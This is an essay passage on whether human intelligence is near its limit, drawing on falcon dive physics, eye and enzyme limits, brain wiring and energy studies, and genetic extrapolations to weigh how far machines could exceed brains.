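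Peregrines aren't the fastest birds in level flight. Mills and colleagues cite a top speed of 27.6 m/s (99 km/h) for them, while Per Henningsson and colleagues measured a common swift at about 31 m/s (112 km/h) in 2010. In 2016 Gary McCracken and colleagues followed Brazilian free-tailed bats in a small plane and reported bursts of about 160 km/h, though other researchers doubted that the tracking was accurate enough.

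| | Speed (km/h) | Compared with the 2005 dive |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine, level flight | 99 | 0.25 |
| Common swift, level flight | 112 | 0.29 |
| Free-tailed bat, level flight (disputed) | 160 | 0.41 |
| Gyrfalcon, tracked dive | 209 | 0.54 |
| Peregrine, 2005 dive | 389 | 1 |
| SR-71 jet, 1976 | 3,530 | 9 |
| X-15 rocket plane, 1967 | 7,274 | 19 |
| Parker Solar Probe, 2024 | 692,000 | 1,800 |
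| Light in a vacuum | 1,079,000,000 | 2,800,000 |

A diving falcon gets most of its speed from gravity, so it isn't quite fair to compare it with a jet in level flight. The gap between animal and machine is wider when both fly level, as the SR-71 flew about 32 times as fast as the swift. The Parker Solar Probe is a better match for the diving falcon because it also got most of its speed by falling, towards the Sun.

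The probe went 1,800 times as fast as the falcon, but light goes about 1,600 times as fast as the probe. So the analogy supports the claim that engineers can far surpass the best animal, but not that they can get close to the physical maximum. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, If Anyone Builds It's supplement to a book on superintelligence, makes the larger claim that machines could get near the physical limits in every respect where brains fall short. That may be true of thinking, but the history of speed isn't evidence for it.

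### Why a falcon can't dive much faster

A diving falcon speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. Its weight is mg, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The air resistance, or drag, is

D = ½ρv²C<sub>d</sub>A

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the falcon's speed, and A is the area of its body seen from the front. C<sub>d</sub> is the *drag coefficient*, which depends mainly on shape and is lower for more streamlined bodies. In a vertical dive, the falcon stops accelerating when D equals mg. Solving for v gives its *terminal speed*:

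v = √(2mg/ρC<sub>d</sub>A)

The model peregrine in the simulations by Mills and colleagues weighs 0.528 kg and has a frontal area of 0.004275 m² (a circle about 7.4 centimetres across) and a drag coefficient of 0.14. In air at sea level (1.225 kg/m³), the formula gives a speed of 119 m/s, or 428 km/h. The full simulation gives 123 m/s.

The drag coefficient is the least certain of these numbers. *Field estimates of body drag coefficient on the basis of dives* reports measured values for bird bodies from 0.14 to 0.4, including 0.24 for a real peregrine body and 0.14 for a smooth model of one. Speed also depends on air density, and skydivers often jump from about 4,000 metres, where the air is a third less dense than at sea level.

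| Drag coefficient | Terminal speed at sea level | At 4,000 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (smooth model) | 428 km/h | 523 km/h |
| 0.24 (real body) | 327 km/h | 400 km/h |
| 0.40 (highest measured for any bird) | 253 km/h | 310 km/h |

With the real body's coefficient, the formula gives about 400 km/h in thin air, so Franklin's figure is plausible. But a peregrine hunting near the ground probably can't go that fast.

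Doubling a falcon's mass without changing its shape would raise its terminal speed by only about 12 per cent. Its frontal area would grow by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59, so its ratio of mass to area would grow by a factor of 2^(1/3). Terminal speed is proportional to the square root of that ratio, so it would grow by a factor of 2^(1/6), or about 1.12.

Vance Tucker's 1998 model of an "ideal falcon", a mathematical glider with the aerodynamic properties of a real falcon, follows the same rule. With a drag coefficient of 0.18, a half-kilogram ideal falcon reaches 89 m/s, and a two-kilogram one, with four times the mass, reaches 112 m/s, which is 26 per cent faster.

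To dive twice as fast, the model peregrine would have to weigh 64 times as much, or 34 kg, far heavier than any living bird that can fly. To match the SR-71, it would have to weigh about 165 tonnes, even ignoring the extra drag near the speed of sound.

A smoother body would help more. If a real peregrine had the drag coefficient of the smooth model, it would dive about 31 per cent faster. Tucker also tried a coefficient of 0.07, which raised the top speeds of his ideal falcons to 138 and 174 m/s, still less than a fifth of the SR-71's speed. So the peregrine's top speed is probably within a factor of two of the design maximum for a diving bird, but the physical maximum is about 2.8 million times higher.

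People can fall faster than falcons. Speed skydivers, who dive head first in tight suits and helmets, have exceeded 500 km/h without an engine. They are less streamlined than a peregrine but weigh well over a hundred times as much. If their shape were the same, the extra mass alone would more than double the terminal speed. Even a record for the "fastest animal" therefore depends on what equipment and starting height are allowed.

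### What selection rewarded

Natural selection favours speed in falcons only as far as it helps them catch prey. Mills and colleagues tested how much it helps by simulating a peregrine attacking a starling. For each optimization, they tried a million random combinations of starting position and steering rule. They counted a catch when the falcon came within 20 centimetres of the starling.

The falcon's best speed depended on how the starling flew. Against a starling that flew straight, the falcon did best by diving from less than 200 metres above it and striking at 35 to 45 m/s, about a third of the falcon's terminal speed. If the starling turned smoothly, the best speed was 50 to 55 m/s. The falcon did best at more than 105 m/s, after diving from about 1,500 metres, only when the starling zigzagged.

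A starling can turn more tightly and roll more quickly than a falcon flying at the same speed. But the forces on a wing grow with speed, so a fast enough falcon can roll as quickly as the starling and pull harder in a turn. In the simulation, a falcon in level flight caught 26 per cent of zigzagging starlings, and one in a fast dive caught about 64 per cent. The diving falcon was more than three times as fast but caught only about two and a half times as many starlings. Its catch rate could not have quadrupled at any speed, because four times 26 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

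In this example, speed corresponds to computation in the ceiling argument, and catching starlings is the result that speed helps produce. The analogy compares only speed. Engineers built the SR-71, which is far faster than a falcon but would be useless for catching starlings. To apply the analogy to minds, we have to say whether we mean how fast a machine can compute or how good its decisions are, because the analogy is much stronger for computing speed.

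The falcon also has to steer, which is the part of hunting closest to thinking. Mills and colleagues used a rule called *proportional navigation*, which guided missiles also use:

turning rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target changes

If N is too low, the falcon corrects its course slowly, and if N is too high, it overreacts, because it is always responding to where the starling was a moment ago. The best value against a zigzagging starling was 2.8. Real falcons attacking artificial targets had a median of 2.6, and missile designers usually choose a value between 3 and 5. So although falcons are far slower than missiles, they may steer almost as well as their bodies allow.

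That doesn't help the ceiling argument, because the falcons' bodies are part of what limits them. The simulated falcon took 50 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. When Mills and colleagues cut the delay to a tenth of a millisecond, high values of N no longer hurt its performance, and it caught every starling from a dive of less than 200 metres, so it no longer needed the long dive. The steering rule was nearly optimal for a falcon with the slower reactions, much as people in Ernst and Banks's ridge experiment did nearly as well as human eyes and hands allow.

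These results come from a simulation with simplified aerodynamics, in which the starlings manoeuvred at random and didn't react to the falcon. But the exact figures don't affect the main point, which is that selection would not have favoured faster falcons once extra speed stopped helping them catch more prey.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kevin Kelly, makes a similar argument about human thinking. Our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended mostly on how they got on with their group. Sometimes being likeable and relying on cleverer companions would have worked better than being clever. If so, the human brain may be further from its design maximum than the falcon is from its own.

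### Traits near the limit and traits far below it

One well-chosen trait, such as the falcon's speed, can't settle whether human intelligence is near the maximum possible, because the same form of argument supports the opposite conclusion when applied to a different trait. The eye can detect a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so no engineer will ever build a detector that responds to less. Someone could argue that since evolution reached the physical maximum for eyes, it has probably reached the maximum for brains too.

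There is good evidence that the human eye can respond to a single photon. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people could see a faint flash when the rod cells in the eye absorbed about 5 to 14 photons. Those photons were spread over about 500 rods, so very few rods could have received two, and one photon must be enough to trigger a rod. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues sent single photons into the eyes of three people and asked them which of two moments had contained one. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time when they felt most confident.

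But the eye loses most of the light that reaches it. In the 1942 experiment, 54 to 148 photons had to reach the front of the eye for the rods to absorb 5 to 14. The best electronic detectors register more than 90 per cent of the photons that reach them. So the eye is at the physical limit for the smallest signal it can detect, but well below the limit for the share of photons it detects.

Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, also reach a physical limit. An enzyme can't process molecules faster than they drift into it. In the 1970s John Albery and Jeremy Knowles showed that triosephosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar, works at close to this rate. Biologists often cite it as a perfect enzyme, but it isn't typical. In 2011 Arren Bar-Even and colleagues compared several thousand enzymes and found that the median was at least a thousand times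 less efficient than the limit allows.

Other traits fall far short whichever way we measure them. The fastest wild cheetah that Alan Wilson and colleagues tracked with a collar ran at 93 km/h, while the jet-powered car Thrust SSC reached 1,228 km/h in 1997. Muscle pulls with about 30 newtons per square centimetre, and an ordinary hydraulic piston can push about a hundred times as hard. The fastest human nerves carry signals at roughly 100 m/s, while electrical signals in a cable travel about two million times faster, at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

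One pattern in these examples is size. A single molecule can detect a photon or rearrange a sugar, and cells are very good at making molecules. Metals, high temperatures and electric currents in wires help to move a large body quickly or send a signal a long way, but animals can't use them in the way engineers do. Selection matters too, since a cell gains little from speeding up an enzyme that is already fast enough. But I chose these examples because they are well known, and a fair sample of evolved traits might show a different pattern.

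Thinking relies on molecules that pass signals between neurons, and Scientific American reports that noise and energy demands may leave little room to improve these. It also relies on long nerve fibres, which carry signals millions of times more slowly than wires. So we shouldn't expect a single answer to whether thinking as a whole is near its limit.

If the size pattern holds, hard thinking probably belongs with running and nerve conduction, because it depends on many parts exchanging signals over distances much larger than a molecule. *Plenty of room above us* puts human ability firmly in that group, calling it a temporary marker that reflects slow neurons and the size of a primate's birth canal. That seems right about the brain's speed and size. But a brain with slow neurons can still master a task with a low ceiling, such as tic-tac-toe, which a child can learn to play perfectly.

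### How thinking differs from speed

A defender of the ceiling argument can object that speed has a unit and a known limit, while intelligence has neither. We know that the falcon is 2.8 million times slower than light because both speeds can be measured in kilometres per hour, but we can't calculate how far the most intelligent animal is from the maximum possible intelligence.

We can still measure how far ahead machines are on individual tasks, such as chess, but not on thinking as a whole. The falcon analogy can make it plausible that intelligence could go far beyond ours, but it can't show how far, and anyone who applies a number from the table to minds is making up the estimate.

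Another objection is that jets go faster because they use fuels and materials that no organism can grow. A peregrine gets its energy from prey such as pigeons, and its proteins would fail at temperatures far below those inside a jet engine. On this view, comparing a bird with an aircraft is unfair because evolution could not have produced an aircraft.

But the analogy is meant to show the gap between the most a particular design can achieve and the most that physics allows. Computer engineers can also use metals and as much electricity as they can pay for, and *Human-level is not the limit* points out that an AI could fill a warehouse.

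The objection has a better version. At a steady speed in level flight, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and power is drag multiplied by speed, so the same aircraft needs about eight times the power to fly twice as fast. We have no similar rule for how much better a machine's decisions get when it does eight times as much computation.

Finally, we have seen jets fly faster than falcons, but when I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, nobody could point to a machine that thought better than people. A sceptic could fairly have said that the falcon analogy assumed what it was meant to prove, since it used engineering that already existed to predict engineering that didn't.

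But long before aircraft existed, people had good reasons to believe that flight faster than a falcon's was possible. In the 1740s the English mathematician Benjamin Robins measured musket balls travelling at more than 400 m/s, about four times as fast as Franklin's falcon. A musket ball can't steer or land, but it showed that physics allows a solid object to move through the air at that speed. Chess and Go engines now provide similar evidence about thinking. Each is superhuman at one narrow task, which shows that human performance is not the limit for that task but leaves open whether one machine could be superhuman at nearly everything.

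### Birds, planes and brains

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses flight to argue about when powerful AI will arrive. He criticizes the common argument that it will take a long time because the brain is complicated, mysterious and efficient, and nobody knows how to copy it.

He imagines two people having the same argument about flying machines in the late 1800s. One thinks engineers will fly within a few years of building engines as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. The other replies that nobody knows how birds steer, or how they soar for hours without flapping, and that flight took billions of generations to evolve.

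Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for early engines and plotted their power-to-weight ratios over time. The ratios rose steadily, and people first achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He concludes that engine power determined the decade in which this happened, though the Wright brothers' ingenuity helped them to be first. He suggests that the corresponding milestone for AI might be a neural network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

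He then explains why the brain would look complicated even if a simple machine could match it. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would expose the child to predators for ten times as long. Evolution therefore favours clever shortcuts that save neurons and learning time, and it can search for them over millions of generations without needing extra resources. An engineer who can use a bigger machine may not need these shortcuts.

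This helps against one version of the ceiling argument, which says that the brain must be close to the best possible thinker because it is so intricate and economical. If the brain would look like that whether or not a larger, cruder machine could beat it, its intricacy is no evidence either way. Kokotajlo notes that birds use energy more efficiently than planes and can take off from rough ground, but planes work fine without these advantages.

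Kokotajlo's argument is about reaching the level of the animal, so it doesn't show that people are far from any maximum. The first aircraft to reach that level could have been the fastest possible. The argument also assumes that more size and training can make up for a cruder design, which a defender of the ceiling argument might deny. Kokotajlo calls flight only weak evidence about when AI will arrive, because it is a single case, and he would like someone to check whether other inventions with a counterpart in nature followed the same pattern. The engine data are also incomplete, and many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes those engines look worse than they were.

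We can learn more about maxima from what happened after the first flight. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane had an airspeed of about 50 km/h, half as fast as a peregrine in level flight. Twenty years later, in November 1923, a Curtiss racing plane reached 429 km/h in level flight, faster than Franklin's falcon in its dive. By 1976 the SR-71 had raised the record for jets to 3,530 km/h. Engineers met no obstacle at the falcon's speed, because the things that limit a falcon don't limit an engine.

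But no crewed jet has officially beaten the SR-71's speed record. Airliners cruise at about 900 km/h, much as they did in 1960, and Concorde, which flew at more than twice that speed, stopped flying in 2003. Physics allows far higher speeds, but passengers wouldn't pay for the fuel. AI could likewise pass human intelligence without slowing down and then level off a few times higher, because the next improvement would cost more than anyone wants to spend.

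## Whether the human brain is near the limit for a brain

The falcon's speed is probably close to the maximum for its design, though far below the maximum that physics allows. The same may be true of the human brain's intelligence. Biologists know a lot about what limits neurons, so they can make a serious case that brains built from them have little room to improve.

### Longer, thicker and thinner wires

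The obvious way to improve a brain is to add neurons, but the wiring between them grows faster than their number. If each of U units had its own line to every other unit, the brain would need U × (U − 1) lines, which is 90 for 10 units and 9,900 for 100. Real brains have far fewer. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about a thousand others. A signal can then get from one module to any other in about two steps.

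Wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. White matter, which consists of long nerve fibres, makes up 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 per cent in humans. On Hofman's trend line, it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little more than twice the size of ours.

Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. They are electrical pulses that travel along fibres called axons, and thicker axons carry them faster. But Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and makes the pulses only about 40 per cent faster. It also quadruples the axon's cross-section, which pushes everything around it further apart, so signals have even further to travel. Fatty insulation called myelin makes pulses about ten times as fast in an axon of the same width, but human brains already have it.

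Thinner axons would let neurons sit closer together, but axons produce their pulses by opening ion channels, protein valves so small that heat alone can open them. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated in 2005 and 2007 that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across, because a single stray opening can then set off a false pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Channels that were harder to open would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

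So every simple improvement makes something else worse. Laughlin doubts that these tradeoffs set a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

### Two calculations of the best size

In the 1990s Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, researchers at the telephone company BT's laboratories, tried to work out how close people are to the best trade-off. Their paper, *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, treats the brain as a system that compares each new signal with everything in memory. They define a brain as more intelligent if it can compare more memories in less time.

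If there are M memory elements and each connects to I others, the number of steps a signal needs to reach all of them is

P = log(M) / log(I)

Each step takes about 2 milliseconds at a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. More connections mean fewer steps, but they take up space, so the signal spends longer travelling. With 10^15 synapses and axons that carry pulses at 10 metres per second, Cochrane and his colleagues get these results:

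| Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Brain diameter | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | about 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The human arrangement is far faster than either extreme. Thicker axons would help only a little. Doubling the signal speed would quadruple the axons' volume and make the brain 59 per cent wider, so signals would cross it only about 26 per cent faster. After allowing for the extra blood vessels, Cochrane and colleagues estimate the gain at 15 per cent. They conclude that the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible performance, which a brain of about twice the volume would reach.

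Some of the paper's numbers are doubtful. Its final section puts people within 10 to 20 per cent of the maximum, without explaining why the figure has changed. It gives the largest effective diameter for a brain as 10 to 20 centimetres, which is an eightfold range in volume. It says that white matter fills about 90 per cent of the brain and that the brain produces 50 watts of heat, whereas Hofman gives 35 per cent and 15 watts. It also repeats the myth that people use less than a tenth of their mental capacity, which, if true, would leave a lot of room for improvement.

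Cochrane and his colleagues argue that performance changes little around the optimum, so errors in the inputs hardly matter. But this doesn't address the problem with their definition of intelligence, which deliberately ignores how good the brain's methods are. The same laptop can play chess badly or better than any person, depending on the program, yet it would get the same score under their model. The anthropologist Robert Barton also objected that processing information need not involve the whole brain, and that new or more specialized structures could evolve. His objection appears in *Brain Not Evolving Any Time Soon* (Porter, 1997), a Reuters story that Mitchell Porter copied to a mailing list.

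In papers from 2001 onwards, Hofman developed his own calculation from measurements of how grey and white matter grow with brain size in monkeys, apes and people. He extends these trends to larger brains and subtracts the predicted cortex and its wiring from the whole, which leaves the space for everything else, including the cerebellum and the brain stem. That space is largest in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and shrinks in bigger ones. A brain of about 8,750 cubic centimetres would consist entirely of cortex and its wiring.

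Hofman estimates that a brain larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size, would work less well. He also estimates that modern humans have about two-thirds of the maximum processing power. In an earlier model by John Prothero and John Sundsten, the best size was 2,800 cubic centimetres, because in a larger brain the openings connecting the folds to the white matter beneath them would have less total area.

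Hofman writes that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but by his own figures the best possible brain would have 50% more processing power than ours. Whether that counts as near depends on what the extra power would do. His model also assumes that processing power peaks at the same brain size as the space outside the cortex, which he infers but doesn't test. The largest brains in his data are human, since no other primate has a larger one, and his best possible brain is more than twice that size.

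Extending a trend like this can mislead if evolution changes the design. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. In primates, most neurons stay nearly the same size, so a human brain fits a similar number into 1.4 kilograms. A biologist who had only rodents to measure might have concluded that a human brain was impossible. Hofman acknowledges the general point and limits his conclusion to brains with the existing body plan.

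### Neurons and transistors

All these limits apply to machines made of neurons. Transistors have their own limits, which in several respects are very far from the brain's. Most of the figures below come from *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong. The figure for the smallest axon comes from Laughlin's calculation.

| | Brain | Computer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signalling rate | About 1,000 per second | About 1 billion per second |
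| Fastest signals | 100 m/s | About 150 million m/s |
| Smallest working parts | Axons 150–200 nanometres across | Transistor gates roughly 15 nanometres long |
| Power | About 10 watts | About 300 watts (a 2021 graphics processor) |

The chip is about a million times faster on both measures of speed. Comparing sizes is less fair to the brain, because a synapse stores a number and multiplies by it, and a chip needs hundreds or thousands of transistors to do the same multiplication. The brain is more energy-efficient. Cannell estimates that the graphics processor performs about as many operations per second as a brain but uses thirty times the power. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the energy that brains use for learning and adaptation over a lifetime orders of magnitude below what modern AI systems use.

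Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the difference in signalling rates to estimate how much faster a machine could think than a person. They assume that the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second and that transistors switch billions of times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural pulse, they estimate that it could still think 10,000 times faster. If David Deutsch is right that minds like ours can differ only in speed and memory, this large speed advantage is one of the few advantages a machine could have.

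The estimate depends on allowing a thousand transistor switches for each pulse. Yudkowsky and Soares call this generous, because biological computation is mostly parallel, with few steps in sequence. But it covers only the information a pulse carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, for which they say there is no agreed figure. With Cannell's rate of 1,000 pulses a second, and a transistor that switches a billion times a second, the same calculation gives a thousandfold speed advantage.

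They offer the figure as a statement about what physics allows. Cannell explains why present hardware falls short of it. In 2021 a single graphics processor could do enough arithmetic to run a network the size of a brain at the brain's own speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory, so an engineer would need about a thousand processors to hold the network. Fetching data from memory is slow, so the processors would run efficiently only if they used each number they fetched for many copies of the network at once. The result would be about a thousand minds thinking at human speed, rather than the one mind thinking a thousand times faster that the clock rates might suggest.

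A designer could avoid the problem by storing each number where the chip uses it, as synapses do. Such a machine would still need more power to run faster. If it matched the brain's 10 watts at the brain's speed and each operation used the same energy, running it 10,000 times faster would take 100 kilowatts. That would be impossible inside a skull but ordinary in a data centre, where about ten racks of servers use that much.

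### How much energy a signal needs

Cannell's main claim is that the brain is already close to the limit on energy efficiency. He thinks it is within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows at a given size. Yudkowsky had said it was about a million times worse than the limit.

Both start from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. In myelinated axons, a pulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. To estimate how many operations a brain can perform, Ralph Merkle calculated in *Brain limits* that each jump uses about 5 × 10^−15 joules. That is about 1.7 million times Landauer's minimum, which supports Yudkowsky.

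Cannell gets a different answer by dividing the wire into pieces a nanometre long, roughly the size of a molecule. He argues that the signal must use the minimum energy again at every piece. A millimetre of wire has a million pieces, so the pulse uses only about twice the minimum for each. The millionfold disagreement is therefore about whether sending a bit along the wire is like erasing it a million times.

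Several critics argued that the human brain is not near the limit for a brain. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil pointed out that information can move any distance without using energy, as the data on a hard drive drifting through space does. The physicist Steven Byrnes objected to treating a wire as a row of separate pieces, each copying a bit from the one before. In a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long, he wrote, the voltage rises along the whole length at once.

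A commenter called spxtr found a counterexample to Cannell's lower bound of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). It is a coaxial cable listed in a catalogue. If someone feeds one watt into a hundred metres of this cable, about nine-tenths of it turns to heat along the way, but in theory the signal that arrives can still carry about 160 billion bits a second. That works out to about 0.06 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre. The cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, but a bound that comes from basic physics should hold for cables too.

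These exchanges were part of a contest with small cash prizes, partly funded by Cannell himself. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organizer, who had once given a talk defending Cannell's view, wrote that the debate had left him "much more skeptical." Two physicists had independently reached similar conclusions in 2020 interviews with Open Philanthropy. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to be near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, Wolpert expects that sending a bit along an axon is very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency, because the neuron uses such complicated machinery to do it.

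Cannell answered that he meant the limits for conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Reversible computers could in theory recover most of that energy, but nobody has built a practical one and few people are trying. He agreed that he should have stated the qualification every time. With it, his claim is much more defensible, but it becomes a claim about a design maximum, the limit for machines that engineers know how to build.

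Even if Cannell is right about those machines, efficiency is the amount of computation per joule, and machines can use more joules. He estimates that a present-day machine with the abilities of a person might need a kilowatt, a hundred times the power he attributes to the brain. It could draw that from a wall socket for about $900 a year, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A person whose brain was as efficient as ours but could use a hundred times the power would have an enormous advantage over the rest of us, and machines can have that advantage.

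A reader of *Brain Efficiency* noticed another way the brain's slowness limits its design. People recognize a picture in a fraction of a second, and a step of neural processing takes about ten milliseconds, so the brain has time for only a few dozen steps. A method that needed far less total work but a thousand sequential steps would take a brain ten seconds, so evolution would never have adopted it. A chip could run it without noticeable delay. The brain's methods may therefore be excellent for slow neurons but poor for a machine.

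### The brain that our ancestors could feed

Cochrane and Hofman ask how good a brain could get. Evolution favored brains whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks, and such a brain may be much smaller than the best possible one.

The main disadvantage of a large brain is that it needs a lot of food. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body needs at rest. In newborns it uses about 65 per cent. According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, a gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to feed a brain with 30 billion neurons, while people feed 86 billion with much less effort. One explanation is cooking, which gets more calories out of the same food. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed another in 1995, arguing that our ancestors could support larger brains because their guts, which also use a lot of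 energy, became smaller.

On either account, brain size depended on the food supply. Doubling the brain would add about a fifth to a person's resting energy needs, or 300 calories a day for someone who needs 1,500. That increase could starve a forager in a bad season, but most people in rich countries could meet it with an extra sandwich a day. If limited food stopped the brain from growing larger, it stopped at the best size for a diet that many people no longer have.

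The birth canal may also have limited brain size. People walk upright on a fairly narrow pelvis, and a baby with a larger head might not fit through it. But a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of its growth happens after birth. Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argued in 2012 that birth comes when it does mainly because the mother can't supply any more energy to the fetus, so this limit too would depend on food. Hofman thinks the pelvis is unlikely to limit the adult brain, since a species can extend childhood. Caesarean sections also now allow babies to bypass the birth canal.

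Heat doesn't seem to be the obstacle to a larger brain either. Cochrane and his colleagues calculated that the brain's radius could double three times before blood vessels, which carry away the heat, took up half the skull.

If evolution had pushed the brain to the limit of what its parts can do, we might also expect people to think about as fast as neurons allow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, reviews nearly a century of measurements and finds that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of ordinary English carries about one bit, because readers can guess most characters from context, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The rates are similar in tasks that involve perception or imagination.

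Nobody knows why the figure is so low, given that the brain has tens of billions of neurons. Perhaps our ancestors never needed to make decisions faster. But the measurements only cover the brain's output, so they don't rule out that the brain does a great deal of useful work to produce each bit.

### Differences among living people

People with brains of about the same size and energy use differ a great deal in what they can do. One reader of Cannell's essay cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive than usual on the same energy. Cannell agreed that von Neumann was remarkable at mental arithmetic but denied that he was evidence of so large a difference. Productivity is a poor measure of ability here, since a slightly better mathematician may prove a theorem that nobody else can.

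Some of the differences seem to come from wiring. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs. The study was small, but its result is what we would expect from the trade-offs.

Genes also account for part of the variation. Twin studies generally attribute more than half of the differences in adult IQ, within the populations they cover, to genetic differences. Many genes contribute. In 2018 James Lee and his colleagues compared the genomes of about 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants associated with how long someone stays in education, each with a tiny effect.

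The physicist Stephen Hsu used this pattern in 2014 to estimate how intelligent a person could be. Imagine 10,000 places in the genome where a person has either a helpful or an unhelpful variant, each equally likely, and suppose that every helpful one adds the same small amount. The average person has 5,000 of them. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is 1,500 points above the average. Hsu gives a figure of more than 1,000 and adds that IQ scores may not mean anything in this range.

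In the same model, the person with the most helpful variants among eight billion people would have about 5,320, and the person with the fewest would have about 4,680. Geneticists have found that the variants' effects mostly add up within that narrow range. Hsu's estimate goes far beyond this evidence by assuming that they keep adding up all the way to 10,000.

Height, like intelligence, depends on thousands of genetic variants whose effects mostly add up, but those effects can't be extrapolated indefinitely. The standard deviation of height among men is about seven centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above the average would be more than eight metres tall. His bones would break, because weight grows with the cube of height and leg strength only with the square. Brains have similar trade-offs. Some variants may help by making axons thicker and others by adding neurons, and a person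 with all of these variants could run out of room in the skull.

Hsu's best reply comes from farming, where breeders have pushed the traits of animals and plants far beyond their original range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues raised three breeds of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, a 1957 breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and a 2005 breed about 4.2. Genetic effects can therefore keep adding up well past what anyone could have predicted from the original flock. But heavy modern chickens tend to have leg and heart problems, which suggests that breeders have started to run into the trade-offs.

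A more modest version of Hsu's argument still holds. A person with 5,500 helpful variants would be 10 standard deviations above the average, far beyond anyone alive, and would still have unhelpful variants at nearly half of the places. Even if the effects shrank considerably as helpful variants accumulated, the best living person would be well below what human genes could produce. This is evidence against the view that evolution has already reached the design maximum. It doesn't show how much better such a person would do at any particular task, because standard deviations only compare people with each other.

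### Were we just the first?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, and that we filled that niche because we got there first. The 2018 blog post *How intelligent are we?*, from Technically Exists, explains the reasoning. Intelligence rose gradually as chimp-like brains evolved into human ones over about five million years. Once a species became clever enough to farm and build, its culture began to change much faster than its genes. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to make us cleverer since then.

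If intelligence had risen at a steady rate for five million years, another 12,000 years would have added about 1/400 of the difference between chimps and people. So on this argument we should expect to be only just above the threshold.

Our species, however, is about 300,000 years old and spent nearly all of that time without farming. If its first members were already clever enough to farm, something else delayed them, perhaps the climate or small populations. People could then be some way above the minimum intelligence needed, though the delay is still only about 6 per cent of the five million years.

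Even if humans have only just enough intelligence for civilization, that doesn't tell us how far above us the maximum is. Technically Exists says that this threshold is unlikely to also be the most intelligence that physics allows. That seems reasonable, since it would be a strange coincidence if the two were the same, but the conclusion then depends on that coincidence being unlikely, not on humans having reached the threshold first. A reader who put the threshold argument to Cannell acknowledged that it reveals little about the limits of biology, and Cannell agreed.

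If the first species to reach the threshold takes over the planet within a few thousand years, we would not see a more intelligent species whether or not one was possible. The argument is therefore still useful against the claim that evolution must have reached a limit because a more intelligent species would otherwise exist by now.

Miles, who argues that no evolved species will ever be cleverer than we are, gives a different reason for the same observation. He describes two ceilings on intelligence. Animals such as chimpanzees are below the first and live in groups of at most about a hundred. Cleverer animals are better at cheating, so only small groups hold together, and small groups can't support writing, scholarship or a complex division of labour. In his view, humans are the one species in a billion that got past the first ceiling, and they reached the second when culture ended selection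 for intelligence.

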